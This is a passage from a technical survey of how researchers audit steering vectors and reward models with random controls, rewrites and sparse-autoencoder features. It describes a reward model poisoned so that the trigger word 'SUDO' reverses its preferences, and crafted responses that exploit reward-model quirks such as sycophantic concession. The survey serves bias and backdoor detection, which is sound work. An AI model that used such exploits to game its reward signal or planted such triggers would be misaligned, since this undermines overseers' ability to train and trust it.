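A fair comparison needs equivalent doses. Equal length doesn't guarantee them, because a network may be very sensitive to some directions and almost indifferent to others, so the team equalised the side effects instead. They steered Qwen on neutral prompts that had nothing to do with sycophancy and measured the KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another, between its predictions with and without the vector. They then adjusted each vector's dose until the divergence was between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking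 at the sycophancy scores. For small doses,

KL ≈ ½c²(vᵀFv) and Δs ≈ √(2·KL) × (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv),

where c is the dose, s is the behaviour score, ∇s is the direction in which s rises fastest, and F is a matrix describing how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. With KL fixed, a vector's effect depends on how much it moves the behaviour relative to how much it disturbs everything else.

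The team used three families of comparison vectors, with 320 in each. The first contained random directions, and the second contained random mixtures of the eight directions along which Qwen's activations vary most. For the third, the team took the difference for each pair of examples used to build the original vector, reversed its sign with probability one half, and averaged the results. These sign-flipped vectors come from the same texts and method as the original, but with scrambled labels.

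| Comparison family | 95th percentile of effect | Vectors matching or beating 4.23 | Adjusted p-value | Spread (SD) of cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| Main activation subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.338 |
| Sign-flipped | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.577 |

The threshold was 0.01 after adjusting for three comparisons, so the vector passed against the first two families and failed against the third. Given the other two results, it could have passed the third comparison with at most two sign-flipped vectors above 4.23, but there were four.

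The preregistered test had a second condition, based on the questions where steering worked worst. The seventh-lowest of the 128 effects was −1.50, so the vector pushed Qwen clearly the wrong way on at least seven questions. This condition failed against all three families. Luo and colleagues did not measure how often it would detect a real effect, so its failure is weaker evidence than the comparison of averages.

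The random directions had an average effect of 1.12, or 26% of the original direction's. Merely disturbing Qwen's activations therefore makes it look less sycophantic on this measure. Without random controls, an auditor would have attributed that part of the effect to the concept.

Steering along a random direction sometimes has as large an effect as steering along the learned one. *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, compared learned bias directions with 100 random ones of the same length. The difference was statistically insignificant in all eight combinations of direction and model. In the combination with the largest gap, the learned direction reduced bias by 0.116 and the random ones by 0.087. With 50 test samples per bias, the study could have missed a modest real difference, but it gives no good reason to attribute the reductions to the learned directions.

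### Why sign-flipped vectors resemble the original

Scrambling the labels can leave some of the concept in the vector. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and each pair's difference is the sum of a component common to all pairs and an individual part that points in a different direction for each pair. With the true signs, the common components add up and the individual parts mostly cancel. When coin tosses set the signs, the common components mostly cancel too, but heads and tails rarely split evenly, so typically about ten common components are left over. The individual parts also add up to about ten times the length of one. The common component therefore makes up roughly the same share of the scrambled vector as of a single pair's difference, and matching the dose scales the shrunken vector back up.

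Luo and colleagues derive the approximate spread of the cosines:

SD of cosine ≈ A = rms(d_i·u) / rms(|d_i|),

where d_i is the difference for pair i, u is the unit vector along the average difference, and rms is the root mean square. The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more of them doesn't help. For the anti-sycophancy vector, A is 0.61 and the measured spread is 0.577. A quarter of the sign-flipped vectors have a cosine above 0.5 with the original, and the four that beat it have cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. They are close to being copies of the vector they were supposed to challenge.

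This makes the test harder for cleaner concepts to pass. If every pair had exactly the same difference, each sign-flipped vector would be either the original vector or its reverse. About half would then have the same effect as the original, so the concept could never pass.

Luo and colleagues still count the result as a failure. The p-value is valid if, without a real concept, each pair's difference would be equally likely to point either way, and that assumption doesn't require the comparison vectors to look different from the original. But the resemblance limits what can be concluded, because the test can't distinguish a vector that misses its concept from one that closely resembles some of its controls. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing A and the distribution of cosines, both of which require only the stored activations.

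Pooling all 960 vectors shows how the effect depends on similarity to the original:

| Average cosine with the original | −0.88 | −0.49 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the original's effect | −80% | −17% | 29% | 54% | 73% | 85% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

Reversing the original vector gave an effect of −3.90, so direction matters. But vectors more than 70 degrees away from the original still produced about 73% of its effect, so a large effect identifies the responsible direction only loosely. The team did this analysis after seeing the results, and it covers one behaviour at one layer of one model.

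### Positive controls and mirrored questions

A failed audit means little unless some vectors can pass it. Luo and colleagues therefore ran the full test on vectors that should make a model continue English text in French, using 512 items and 999 comparison vectors per family. These vectors passed every condition in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for making text less toxic passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

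The three passes offer only limited reassurance. In these runs the team reversed exactly eight pairs in every block of sixteen, which cancels most of the common component. The sign-flipped vectors were therefore probably less similar to the original than in the sycophancy audit, which made the control easier to pass. None of the three results still passed when a sensitivity check allowed the assumption about signs to be wrong by a factor of 1.10. French is also an easier target than sycophancy, which Fein and colleagues class among the biases that are hard to remove along a single direction.

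Another check varied the questions instead of the vector. For each of 64 facts, Luo and colleagues wrote one prompt in which the user is wrong and a matching one in which the user is right. A vector that promotes truth should raise the score for the correct answer in the first and not lower it in the second. They tested two models with two scoring methods each. In all four cases, steering raised the score for correcting users who were wrong. In three of the four, it also lowered the score for the correct answer when the user was right, which suggests that the vector made the models contradict users in general. The first kind of prompt alone would not have revealed this, so an agreement vector in a reward model needs both tests.

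### Matching doses when the output is one number

Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that researchers usually tune steering strength ad hoc. An auditor can't apply the KL method directly to a reward model, because it outputs a score, not a distribution over next tokens. The nearest equivalent is the probability that one response beats another, σ(gap). An auditor could steer both responses in a set of neutral preference pairs and match vectors by how much those probabilities change.

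Matching doses by divergence works at an early layer but fails at the last one. There, normalisation aside, steering both responses leaves the reward gap unchanged, so every dose of every vector has a divergence of zero. Steering only one response in each pair doesn't solve the problem, because the gap then changes by α(w_r·v), which is the effect the audit is meant to measure. Matching doses on that change would force every vector to have the same effect. At the last layer, the dose has to be based on the activations themselves.

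One natural unit is the distance between typical positive and negative examples, which is the length of the concept vector before rescaling. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* projected activations onto the line through the two class means and found that steering was weaker and less consistent where the classes overlapped more along that line.

Random comparison vectors have no classes, so their steering strength must be measured in another unit, such as the standard deviation of ordinary activations along each vector. Steering would then be weaker along directions in which real responses barely differ. Nadaf's use of equal-length vectors does not adjust for this variation.

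In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) scale doses to the range of concept scores that their language models naturally produce. They also remove any of the concept already in an input before adding the new dose, so every input ends up at the same level. Setting two responses to the same level in a reward model would change what the test measures, because it would remove the concept's contribution to the gap between their rewards.

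Another approach is to limit the damage to other abilities. After removing a bias direction, Fein and colleagues check that accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, falls by no more than five percentage points. *HARVE* (2026), a method for editing reward heads, sets the strength of its edit to maximise improvement on the target problem while tracking accuracy on another benchmark, RM-Bench. That is reasonable for a repair, but an audit that picks the strength with the best result on the target will exaggerate the effect. Luo and colleagues avoided this by setting every strength before looking at the outcome.

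### What a random cosine can rule out

At the last layer, slopes are proportional to cosines, so a concept direction's cosine with w_r can be compared with the cosines expected by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, the squared cosines between w_r and any complete set of perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/4,096. The cosine of a random direction with w_r has a mean of zero, so its standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. Luo and colleagues measured a spread of 0.014 in Qwen, whose activations have 5,120 dimensions. This follows the same rule, since 1/√5,120 ≈ 0.014.

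The six alignments on Skywork range from 0.245 to 0.340, which is 16 to 22 standard deviations above zero, so chance is not a credible explanation for any of them. But confidence and hedging, which are nearly opposite concepts, both pass this test, at 16.7 and 15.7 standard deviations. Even ArmoRM's smallest alignment, 0.047 for formality, is three standard deviations from zero. Passing shows only that a vector is related to the reward, and a vector for almost any systematic difference between good and bad text would pass.

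The comparison within Qwen's main subspace shows how much the benchmark changes when random directions come only from the eight dimensions where activations vary most. If the anti-sycophancy vector lay entirely within those dimensions, its cosines with random directions there would have a spread of 1/√8 ≈ 0.354. The measured spread was 0.338, which implies that about nine tenths of the vector's squared length lies in the subspace. Similarly, if Skywork's w_r lay within an 11-dimensional subspace, its typical cosine with random directions there would be 1/√11 ≈ 0.30, about the same as with Skywork's concepts. Nobody has reported how much of w_r lies in Skywork's main activation subspace, but it would be easy to calculate.

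*HARVE* provides evidence of a shared component in a closely related Skywork model. It builds a style direction by contrasting long responses with short ones, and separate directions for several kinds of answer that the model wrongly scored highly. These separate directions have an average cosine of 0.52 with the style direction. An auditor who tested them against random vectors would find them all highly significant, even though much of each one is general style.

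A more demanding comparison for Skywork would use vectors built by the same method from the same kind of examples, but for concepts that should have no effect, such as whether a response begins with a vowel. If these vectors also had alignments near 0.3, the way the vectors are built would be producing the alignment. Sign-flipped versions of Nadaf's six vectors would also help, as long as the auditor reported how closely they resembled the originals.

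### Activations outside their normal range

Even a vector that beats every comparison may work by producing activations that the model never has on real text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen in a small network whose activations have four coordinates. Class A contains the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). A positive output means class A. The mean difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

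Adding the steering vector to the first B example gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The fourth coordinate is now negative, which never happens in the natural examples. One neuron in the next layer computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs zero unless the result is positive. For the four natural examples the result is 0, 0, −1 and −2, so the neuron outputs zero. For the steered example the result is 0.5, and that neuron alone flips the output to A. The second B example also flips to A, but through a neuron that the network also uses for natural examples of A. Both flips look like successful steering, but only the second shows how the network recognises A.

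In real networks, Grant and colleagues found that three common interventions, including adding a mean difference, all moved activations away from their natural distribution. They call such a shift harmless when it doesn't affect the rest of the network and pernicious when it activates hidden pathways. Some shifts have no visible effect on one set of prompts but change the output on another, so they recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and testing it in varied contexts.

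Steering along a straight line may push activations outside their natural range even at moderate strengths. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested a language model on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Straight-line steering moved the model's answers far from their usual patterns, while steering along a curve fitted to its natural activations kept them close.

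Steering a reward model's last layer avoids this problem because there are no later neurons to switch on. The problem arises when an auditor steers an earlier layer, but earlier layers are also where steering can reveal something that the cosine does not.

Nadaf's check for abnormal activations, designed for patching, runs the model on ordinary text and estimates the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of each component's activations. The covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The check then computes the Mahalanobis distance of an altered activation a:

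D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)).

In one dimension, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. The library flags any patch with a D above 2. It labels a flagged patch pernicious if the patch also changes the score by at least a tenth of the original gap between the responses, and harmless otherwise.

A threshold of 2 on the Mahalanobis distance D is sensible in one dimension but far too low in 4,096. Each dimension adds about 1 to D², so if ordinary activations are roughly normally distributed, they lie about √4,096 = 64 from their own mean, nearly all of them between 62 and 66. Unless the code rescales the distance, the check would flag every activation, including untouched ones. Raising the threshold to 66 would make the check miss large changes, because a push of five standard deviations along one direction adds about 25 to D² and moves D only from 64 to 64.2. Estimating an invertible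 covariance matrix Σ also takes more than 4,096 sample activations.

A more informative measure for steering is how many standard deviations the dose moves an activation along v itself. In the four-coordinate example, both A examples have a component of 0.58 along the unit vector v, and the wrongly flipped B example reaches 0.87. Checking for later neurons that fire only under steering would catch unusual combinations that this measure misses.

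Steering too strongly may also explain a result in *SteerRM* (2026), a study of formatting bias in reward models. It built a formatting direction from 500 pairs of identically worded responses, one with Markdown (symbols that produce headings, lists and bold text) and one without. Subtracting the direction cut Skywork's average accuracy on RM-Bench from 70.3% to 52.1%. *SteerRM* attributes the drop to content quality mixed into the direction.

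The breakdown by difficulty suggests another possibility, that the edit was too strong. Accuracy rose from 47.3% to 81.5% where the wrong answer was better formatted, but fell from 88.9% to 20.8% where the right answer was, so the model had started to prefer plain text. The method subtracted the full vector from every response, including those with no formatting to remove. It also repeated the subtraction at each layer it edited, even though the residual stream already carried the earlier subtractions forward. Either explanation could account for the fall in accuracy on pairs with identical formatting, from 74.9% to 54.0%. Repeating the experiment at a tenth, a quarter and half of the strength would help distinguish them.

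### Rewriting responses twice

The controls so far all depend on access to the activations. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) estimates a concept's effect on the reward from text alone. Simply comparing each response's score with the score of a language model's rewrite, meant to change only the attribute, would not isolate that effect. Rewriting models also fix typos, tidy the prose and alter the tone, and the reward model responds to those changes too.

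*RATE* corrects for this by rewriting twice. The first rewrite reverses the attribute and the second restores it, and the method compares the two rewrites with each other, leaving out the original. If a response has the attribute, the estimated effect is

R(second rewrite) − R(first rewrite),

and if it lacks the attribute, the order is reversed. Both texts have been through the rewriter, so its habits should cancel when averaged over many responses.

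In one test, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much beginning with a vowel affects the reward. The true effect should be about zero. One misspelled review scored −7.6. Rewriting it to begin with a consonant also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Rewriting it again to restore the vowel left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the reward by two points, while comparing the two rewrites shows no effect. As the team added more typos, the first estimate became increasingly wrong and the second stayed near zero.

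The correction also matters for ordinary text. ArmoRM gave one short, informal answer about video games a score of 0.117, a longer rewrite 0.155, and a shortened version of that rewrite 0.147. Comparing the original with the first rewrite puts the effect of length at 0.038, while comparing the two rewrites puts it at 0.007. Most of the apparent reward for length came from other improvements the rewriter made. Across several leading reward models, Reber and colleagues also found much smaller length effects than a plain comparison of long and short responses suggests. They concluded that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of how it is measured.

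*RATE* assumes that the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the attribute's effect. One of the paper's examples appears to break the first assumption. When asked to make an answer about a criminal justice degree more negative, the rewriter changed what the degree is "able to" provide into what it is "unable to" provide. ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the second rewrite restored the positive tone. The method attributes the whole 0.070 difference between the two rewrites to sentiment, although the factual claim had also changed. Length is similarly difficult to isolate, because lengthening an answer usually means adding information.

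A text-based test can also miss a real effect. Cyberey and colleagues audited language models on simulated court, credit, admissions and medical decisions. They often found substantial bias by steering along gender and race where changing explicit mentions of those attributes in the text showed little. *RATE* would be a stronger comparison for a steering audit because it uses full rewrites, which can alter subtler cues than a word swap can.

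For Skywork, a few hundred double rewrites each for verbosity and confidence would show whether the positive steering slopes or the negative scores on two or three paired texts were misleading. The rewritten pairs would also be good for building concept vectors, since unintended changes introduced by rewriting would largely cancel there too. At the last layer, however, the slope for such a vector, multiplied by the vector's original length, would reproduce *RATE*'s estimate, apart from normalisation. For an independent check, an auditor would have to build the vector from one set of responses and run *RATE* on another.

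## Individual features and neurons behind a reward score

A sparse autoencoder gives researchers thousands of features to examine. They have used these features to look for unexpected influences on a reward model's score, and to find the parts of the model that respond to a known bias so they can switch those parts off.

### An early search through a preference model

In 2024, a researcher examined a preference model (another name for a reward model) with about 7 billion parameters. It was fine-tuned from the language model GPT-J on the preference dataset hh-rlhf. A collaborator trained sparse autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20, using 125 million tokens of web text and hh-rlhf dialogues.

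Removing every feature in turn would have been very slow, so the researcher first estimated the effects with a method called attribution patching. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the reward r changes with a feature's activation f_i:

change in r when feature i is removed ≈ −f_i × ∂r/∂f_i.

The researcher calculated the gradient at four steps instead of one to make the estimate more accurate, then removed, one at a time, the 300 features with the largest estimated effects. The texts were the 2,000 preference pairs, out of about 155,000, with the largest gaps between chosen and rejected responses.

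One feature in layer 12 was active on the word "know" after "I don't". Removing it from a chosen response raised the reward from 4.79 to 6.02. It was inactive on the rejected response, whose reward didn't change. Other features lowered the reward for repeated text and for fragments of web addresses. The features that raised the reward included several for the exchange "Thank you. No problem!" and several for conceding that the user was right.

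The researcher then used these features to write bad responses that scored well. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to "France's capital is Paris" raised the reward considerably, though it added nothing to the answer. Having the assistant say that it had been wrong and the user was right also raised the reward a lot, on questions as simple as who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*. Removing the three features for conceding lowered the reward, but not to its original level. After a couple of hours of trying, the researcher still could not fully explain the difference in reward in most of these examples.

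### What removing a feature measures

Removing a feature shows whether the reward for a particular text depended on it. Adding a concept vector shows how the reward would change if the activation were different, even if no real text produces such an activation. At the last layer, leaving normalisation aside, steering both responses in a pair equally leaves the gap between them unchanged, but removing feature i changes it by

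−(w_r·d_i) × (f_i,chosen − f_i,rejected).

The strength of this intervention depends on the text. In the "I don't know" example, the feature was active on only one response, so removing it widened the reward gap between the two responses by 1.23 points. For comparison, the average gap was 1.36 points on the part of hh-rlhf the model was trained on.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that a steering vector may activate an unintended correlated feature elsewhere in the network. Removing a feature reduces this risk because it changes nothing on texts where the feature is inactive, and where the feature is active, the change is no larger than the feature's own contribution.

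Removing a feature can reveal a reward model's preference only if the test texts contain what that feature represents. If the model strongly favours a phrase that never appears in those texts, removing the feature for that phrase has no effect, but steering along its direction could still reveal the preference.

### Why the early results may not generalise

The researcher named several limits. The 2,000 pairs were the ones on which the model was most confident, so the study could easily have missed features that matter in closer comparisons. The autoencoders for later layers were worse and harder to interpret. The invented responses were all under 100 tokens and did not cover multi-turn conversations. Features active on film titles and famous names didn't lead to any working example.

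One reader of the audit asked whether the method was better than reading high-scoring responses, guessing what they have in common and editing a response to check. The researcher replied that features can catch accidental changes in such edits. For example, someone who shortens a response to test for length bias may also delete its final full stop, and the autoencoder would show that a punctuation feature had changed. That is a good argument for using features alongside edited text, but the audit did not compare the two approaches.

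Another problem was that the reward model was poor. The researcher agreed, and blamed inconsistent training data, weak separation between chosen and rejected responses, and the use of GPT-J, which at 7 billion parameters lacks the most complex features. One reader counted phrases in hh-rlhf and found that the model's dislike of web addresses and "I don't know" reflected real patterns in the data. Many pairs went against those patterns, but nobody checked whether the model got them wrong. The same reader suggested that the model might judge ordinary responses more sensibly than invented ones. The "Thank you. No problem!" responses fit that explanation, because an assistant rarely thanks itself. The audit is therefore good evidence that features can expose exploitable quirks, but it doesn't tell us much about how modern reward models judge normal text.

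### Removing formatting features

*SteerRM* applied the approach to newer reward models and to a bias chosen in advance, the preference for Markdown formatting. It tested both the mean-difference edit that badly damaged Skywork's accuracy and an edit that removes only a few features.

The 500 pairs came from GPT-4.1 mini, which wrote a formatted answer and then deleted the Markdown without changing the wording. The pairs were divided equally among chat, reasoning, mathematics and code. *SteerRM* ran both versions through the reward model and used existing autoencoders, trained on the base Llama-3.1-8B language model, to convert the activations into 131,072 features per layer. For each feature j, it averaged the activation over the tokens of each response and subtracted the plain version's average from the formatted version's. It then gave the feature a score:

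score_j = mean difference / (variation between pairs + a small constant),

with both quantities first rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across all layers. The ten highest-scoring features, out of those more active on formatted text, became the targets. When the reward model scores a new response, the method sets these features to zero, rebuilds the activation from the remaining ones and passes the result to the next layer.

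The rule favours consistency over size. A feature with a rescaled mean difference of 0.05 and variation of 0.01 scores about 5, while one with a mean difference of 0.5 and variation of 0.5 scores about 1. The rule also does not use the reward. It finds features that respond to formatting, and only the later accuracy test shows whether they affect the reward score.

RM-Bench provides that test. Compared with the incorrect answer, the correct answer has better formatting in the easy split, the same formatting in the normal split, and worse formatting in the hard split. The table gives accuracy before and after the edit.

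| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Change on hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 | +9.2 |
| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 | +7.4 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 | +7.3 |
| Base-RM | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 | +3.4 |
| Ins-RM | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 | +6.3 |
| Tulu | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 | +10.3 |
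| GRM (Gemma-based) | 87.6 → 83.3 | 68.2 → 68.1 | 39.1 → 44.8 | +5.7 |

Across the six Llama-based models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the hard split and fell by 5.1 on the easy split and 1.0 on the normal split. Removing a formatting preference should produce this pattern. The Gemma-based model, tested with a different set of autoencoders, showed the same pattern.

However, the edit raises average accuracy for the six Llama models by only about half a point. It also leaves most of the bias in place, shrinking the average gap between easy and hard accuracy from 41.9 points to 29.5. Length probably explains part of the remaining gap. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports that correcting only for response length raised another reward model's hard accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% but lowered its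 easy accuracy from 88.4% to 59.6%. RM-Bench's better-formatted answers must therefore also tend to be longer, and removing Markdown features would not fix a preference for length.

*SteerRM* also tested the method on politeness by adding phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers for 200 mathematics and code problems. Skywork's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%, and removing politeness features raised it to 66.0%. Those percentages correspond to 131, 122 and 132 correct choices, so the recovery is a net change of ten problems. *SteerRM* doesn't report the edited model's accuracy on the problems without the added phrases, which would show whether the edit specifically counteracted politeness.

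Features found in one model had less predictable effects in others. Removing Skywork's ten features from Tulu raised hard accuracy by 28.4 points, but lowered easy accuracy by 37.7 and normal accuracy by 10.4. Tulu was then more accurate when the wrong answer was better formatted than when the right one was. The models evidently share some formatting features but use them differently, so an auditor can't assume that a feature has the same effect on the reward in two models, even if both started from the same language model.

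### The effect of rebuilding the activation

If e is the part of the activation h that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, *SteerRM*'s edit gives

h_edited = h − e − Σ f_i·d_i,

where the sum covers the removed features. Some of the change in the reward may therefore come from losing e.

*SteerRM* measured how much rebuilding the activations changes the reward when no features are removed. In layers 0 to 9, the average change ranged from 0.65 to 1.14 points. The errors grew sharply after layer 9, probably because reward-model training had changed the later layers most, so the method uses only the first ten layers. But a change of one point could reverse a close comparison, unless it affected both responses about equally. *SteerRM* doesn't report RM-Bench accuracy for rebuilt activations with every feature left in, a control that would show whether rebuilding alone affects accuracy.

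Another experiment in *SteerRM* partly fills the gap. When *SteerRM* selected features using 100 pairs instead of 500, six of the ten features stayed the same. The edit still rebuilt the activations, but Skywork's hard accuracy rose by only 1.4 points instead of 9.2, and its easy and normal accuracy changed by less than a point. Rebuilding is therefore unlikely to explain the main result, although the two sets of features may have come from different layers. *SteerRM* calls the performance with 100 or more pairs comparable to the default, but the gain on the hard split depends heavily on which few features are removed.

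The simplest remedy is to subtract only the chosen features from the original activation, h − Σ f_i·d_i, which keeps e. The edit then has no effect on tokens where none of the chosen features is active.

### Selected features against random ones

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for features that make a reward model reverse its preference after a change that shouldn't matter, using random features as a control. It tested three kinds of change. In the first, GPT-4o repeatedly reworded the parts of both responses that most affected the reward, stopping once the preference reversed. The second added a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. The third inserted the word "SUDO" into the prompt of a model whose training data had been deliberately poisoned to make it reverse its preferences whenever that word appears.

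The study trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on layer 12 of each model. It selected the 200 features whose average activation rose most after a change and reduced them almost to zero. For comparison, it did the same with 200 random features, and separately subtracted a mean-difference vector from the activations. The table shows how often each edit restored the poisoned model's correct preference on pairs where the change had reversed it.

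| Change to the text | Mean-difference vector | 200 random features | 200 selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger word | 0.8% | 14.1% | 95.1% |
| Added warning and endorsement | 21.9% | 27.0% | 50.4% |
| Rewording | 31.6% | 34.8% | 35.4% |

The selected features clearly matter for the trigger word, but for rewording they do no better than random ones. Random features restored a third of the reworded pairs, probably because rewording stopped as soon as the preference reversed. This would have left many pairs with a gap just below zero, which almost any disturbance could push back above it. Without the random control, the 35.4% would have looked like evidence that the study had found the responsible features.

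The control also shows that rebuilding itself lowers accuracy. On unaltered pairs that the model had originally ranked correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 86.7% with random features removed and to 84.8% with the features selected for rewording removed. Most of the drop therefore had little to do with which features the study chose. It must come from rebuilding, because 200 features are 1.2% of the dictionary, and removing a random 200 leaves nearly all of the active features in place.

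The edit for rewording damaged another of the study's models, Skywork-Qwen3-4B, more severely, reducing its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to 59.6%. Accuracy on mathematics fell from 73.2% to 37.2%, while accuracy on safety rose from 92.0% to 93.1%. The autoencoder had been trained only on hh-rlhf dialogues, many of them about safety, so it probably reconstructed activations from mathematical text poorly. Edits using features selected from other changes and another dataset gave similar overall accuracy, between 57.9% and 59.8%. A different repair, which calculates a correction from the features and adds it to the final reward without altering the activations, kept accuracy at 83.0%. These results suggest that the autoencoder's reconstruction caused the drop.

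### Neurons selected by correlation

Shinoda and colleagues edited neurons, the individual numbers that a network's sublayers compute. They measured five surface properties of 500 examples from RewardBench: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. For each property, they computed Spearman's correlation (how closely two rankings agree) between each neuron's activation at the last token and the amount of the property. They then ranked the neurons by this correlation, selected neurons from both ends, and fixed each one at its median activation.

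Fixing a neuron at the same value for both responses removes its direct contribution to the difference between their reward scores. Using the median as that value keeps the neuron within its normal range. Shinoda and colleagues also tried zero, but the median worked better.

A high correlation doesn't show that a neuron represents the property. Longer answers tend to contain more detail, so a neuron that tracks detail could rank near the top for length. *SteerRM*'s identically worded pairs largely avoid this problem. Ranking also selects neurons even when the correlations are weak. Shinoda and colleagues took the 5,000 neurons at each end of one model's length ranking, which covered 1.25 million. If the neurons were independent and unrelated to length, the 5,000th would still have a correlation of about 0.12 over 500 examples. Single neurons are also awkward to edit because they often respond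 to several unrelated concepts, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes.

The effect on accuracy was small. In GRM, a 2-billion-parameter model, Shinoda and colleagues fixed 21,500 neurons, or 1.7% of the total, and accuracy on RM-Bench's hard split rose from 45.7% to 47.6%. In the larger FsfairX, they fixed 1,900 neurons, and accuracy on the hard split fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. A simple length penalty raised FsfairX's overall accuracy from 71.3% to 73.0%, while the neuron edit left it almost unchanged at 71.2%.

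They also used the edited reward models to label preference pairs, and trained language models on those pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model during training. Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 39.5% when the edited FsfairX labelled the pairs, compared with 37.8% when the original did. But the edited FsfairX chose the longer response 63.4% of the time, up from 63.2%, and favoured bold text slightly more, so less biased labels are unlikely to explain the improvement. GRM's results fit that explanation better, as its preference for longer responses fell from 54.9% to 51.7% and Llama's win rate rose from 37.5% to 41.9%.

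Both studies found surface properties mainly in the early layers. *SteerRM* found most of its leading formatting features in layers 1 to 3, but it searched only the first ten of 32 layers. Shinoda and colleagues searched every layer and still found most of their neurons in the early ones, which makes their evidence stronger. Neither result shows where the network turns formatting into reward, because later layers can use information that early layers write to the residual stream.

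### Building the features into the reward model

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid the rebuilding problem by making the features part of the reward model. Their model, SARM, keeps the first half of a Llama language model, converts the activation at the last token into features, and calculates the reward directly from them:

r = Σ z_i·w_i,

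where z_i is the activation of feature i and w_i is its learned weight. In the version based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, at most 192 of 65,536 features are active for any response, so every reward is a sum of at most 192 known terms. Nadaf's library calculates similar terms for an ordinary reward model, but there the part of the activation that the autoencoder misses can also affect the reward.

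A feature that Zhang and colleagues label as harmful actions and advice has a weight of −0.000877, and one labelled as calculations and programming has a weight of +0.000801. As with steering slopes, how much a weight matters also depends on how widely the feature's activation varies between responses.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing a feature's weight changes the reward model's preferences. They picked a safety feature using a score from *SAFER* (2025), a method for revising safety preference data, and multiplied the feature's weight by a constant. Rewards rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts, while the distribution of rewards for all other responses barely changed. But those other responses included both rejected responses to safety prompts and all responses unrelated to safety, so a rise in rewards for the rejected ones could have gone unnoticed. Reporting the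 reward gap between preferred and rejected responses to the same prompts would show whether the model had become better at distinguishing them.

Being readable did not make SARM less accurate. Its largest version scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for Skywork. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4%, so the learned features help. However, SARM is a new model, and its weights don't show how an existing reward model such as Skywork works.

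### Split features and misleading labels

An autoencoder may divide one concept among several features. In the GPT-J preference model, removing a single repeated-text feature didn't close the reward gap between responses that repeated themselves and those that did not. The researcher found a second feature, active on punctuation after repeated text, and removing both equalized several of the rewards. The cosine similarity between the two features' directions was 0.14, so a search for near-duplicates might have missed the second one. When a concept is split like this, removing one feature underestimates the concept's effect, and a ranking of single features may place each of the concept's features too low to notice.

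Labels can also be misleading. One formatting feature that *SteerRM* found has an automatic label about data structures and functions in programming, but in the example texts it responds to Markdown's symbols for bold and italics. Another is active on the asterisks and dashes that separate comments in code, so removing it could discard information about code as well as formatting. An auditor who searched only the labels would have missed the first feature and might have misjudged the second.

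SARM's features have the same problem, even though their weights are exact. The examples for its "ethical considerations" feature include advice never to request sensitive information by email, but also "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The positive weight might reward ethical content, polite closing remarks or both. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder's features are not guaranteed to match human concepts. For this feature, scoring the same answers with and without the closing remark would show how much of the reward comes from politeness.

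## Adding and removing directions for length, uncertainty and sycophancy

Fein and colleagues (ICML 2026) tried a simpler repair than editing features or neurons. They removed one or a few directions from the activation just before the reward head. They tested five reward models. Three are from Skywork's second generation, which is newer than the model Nadaf steered, and are based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B. The fourth is a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI below), and the fifth is DeBERTa, an older and much weaker model from OpenAssistant.

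The edit worked well for expressed uncertainty, fairly well for length, inconsistently for answer position and poorly for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues call a bias low-complexity if the edit works on it and high-complexity if it doesn't. They also classify a preference for particular models' writing styles as high-complexity.

### What the projection removes

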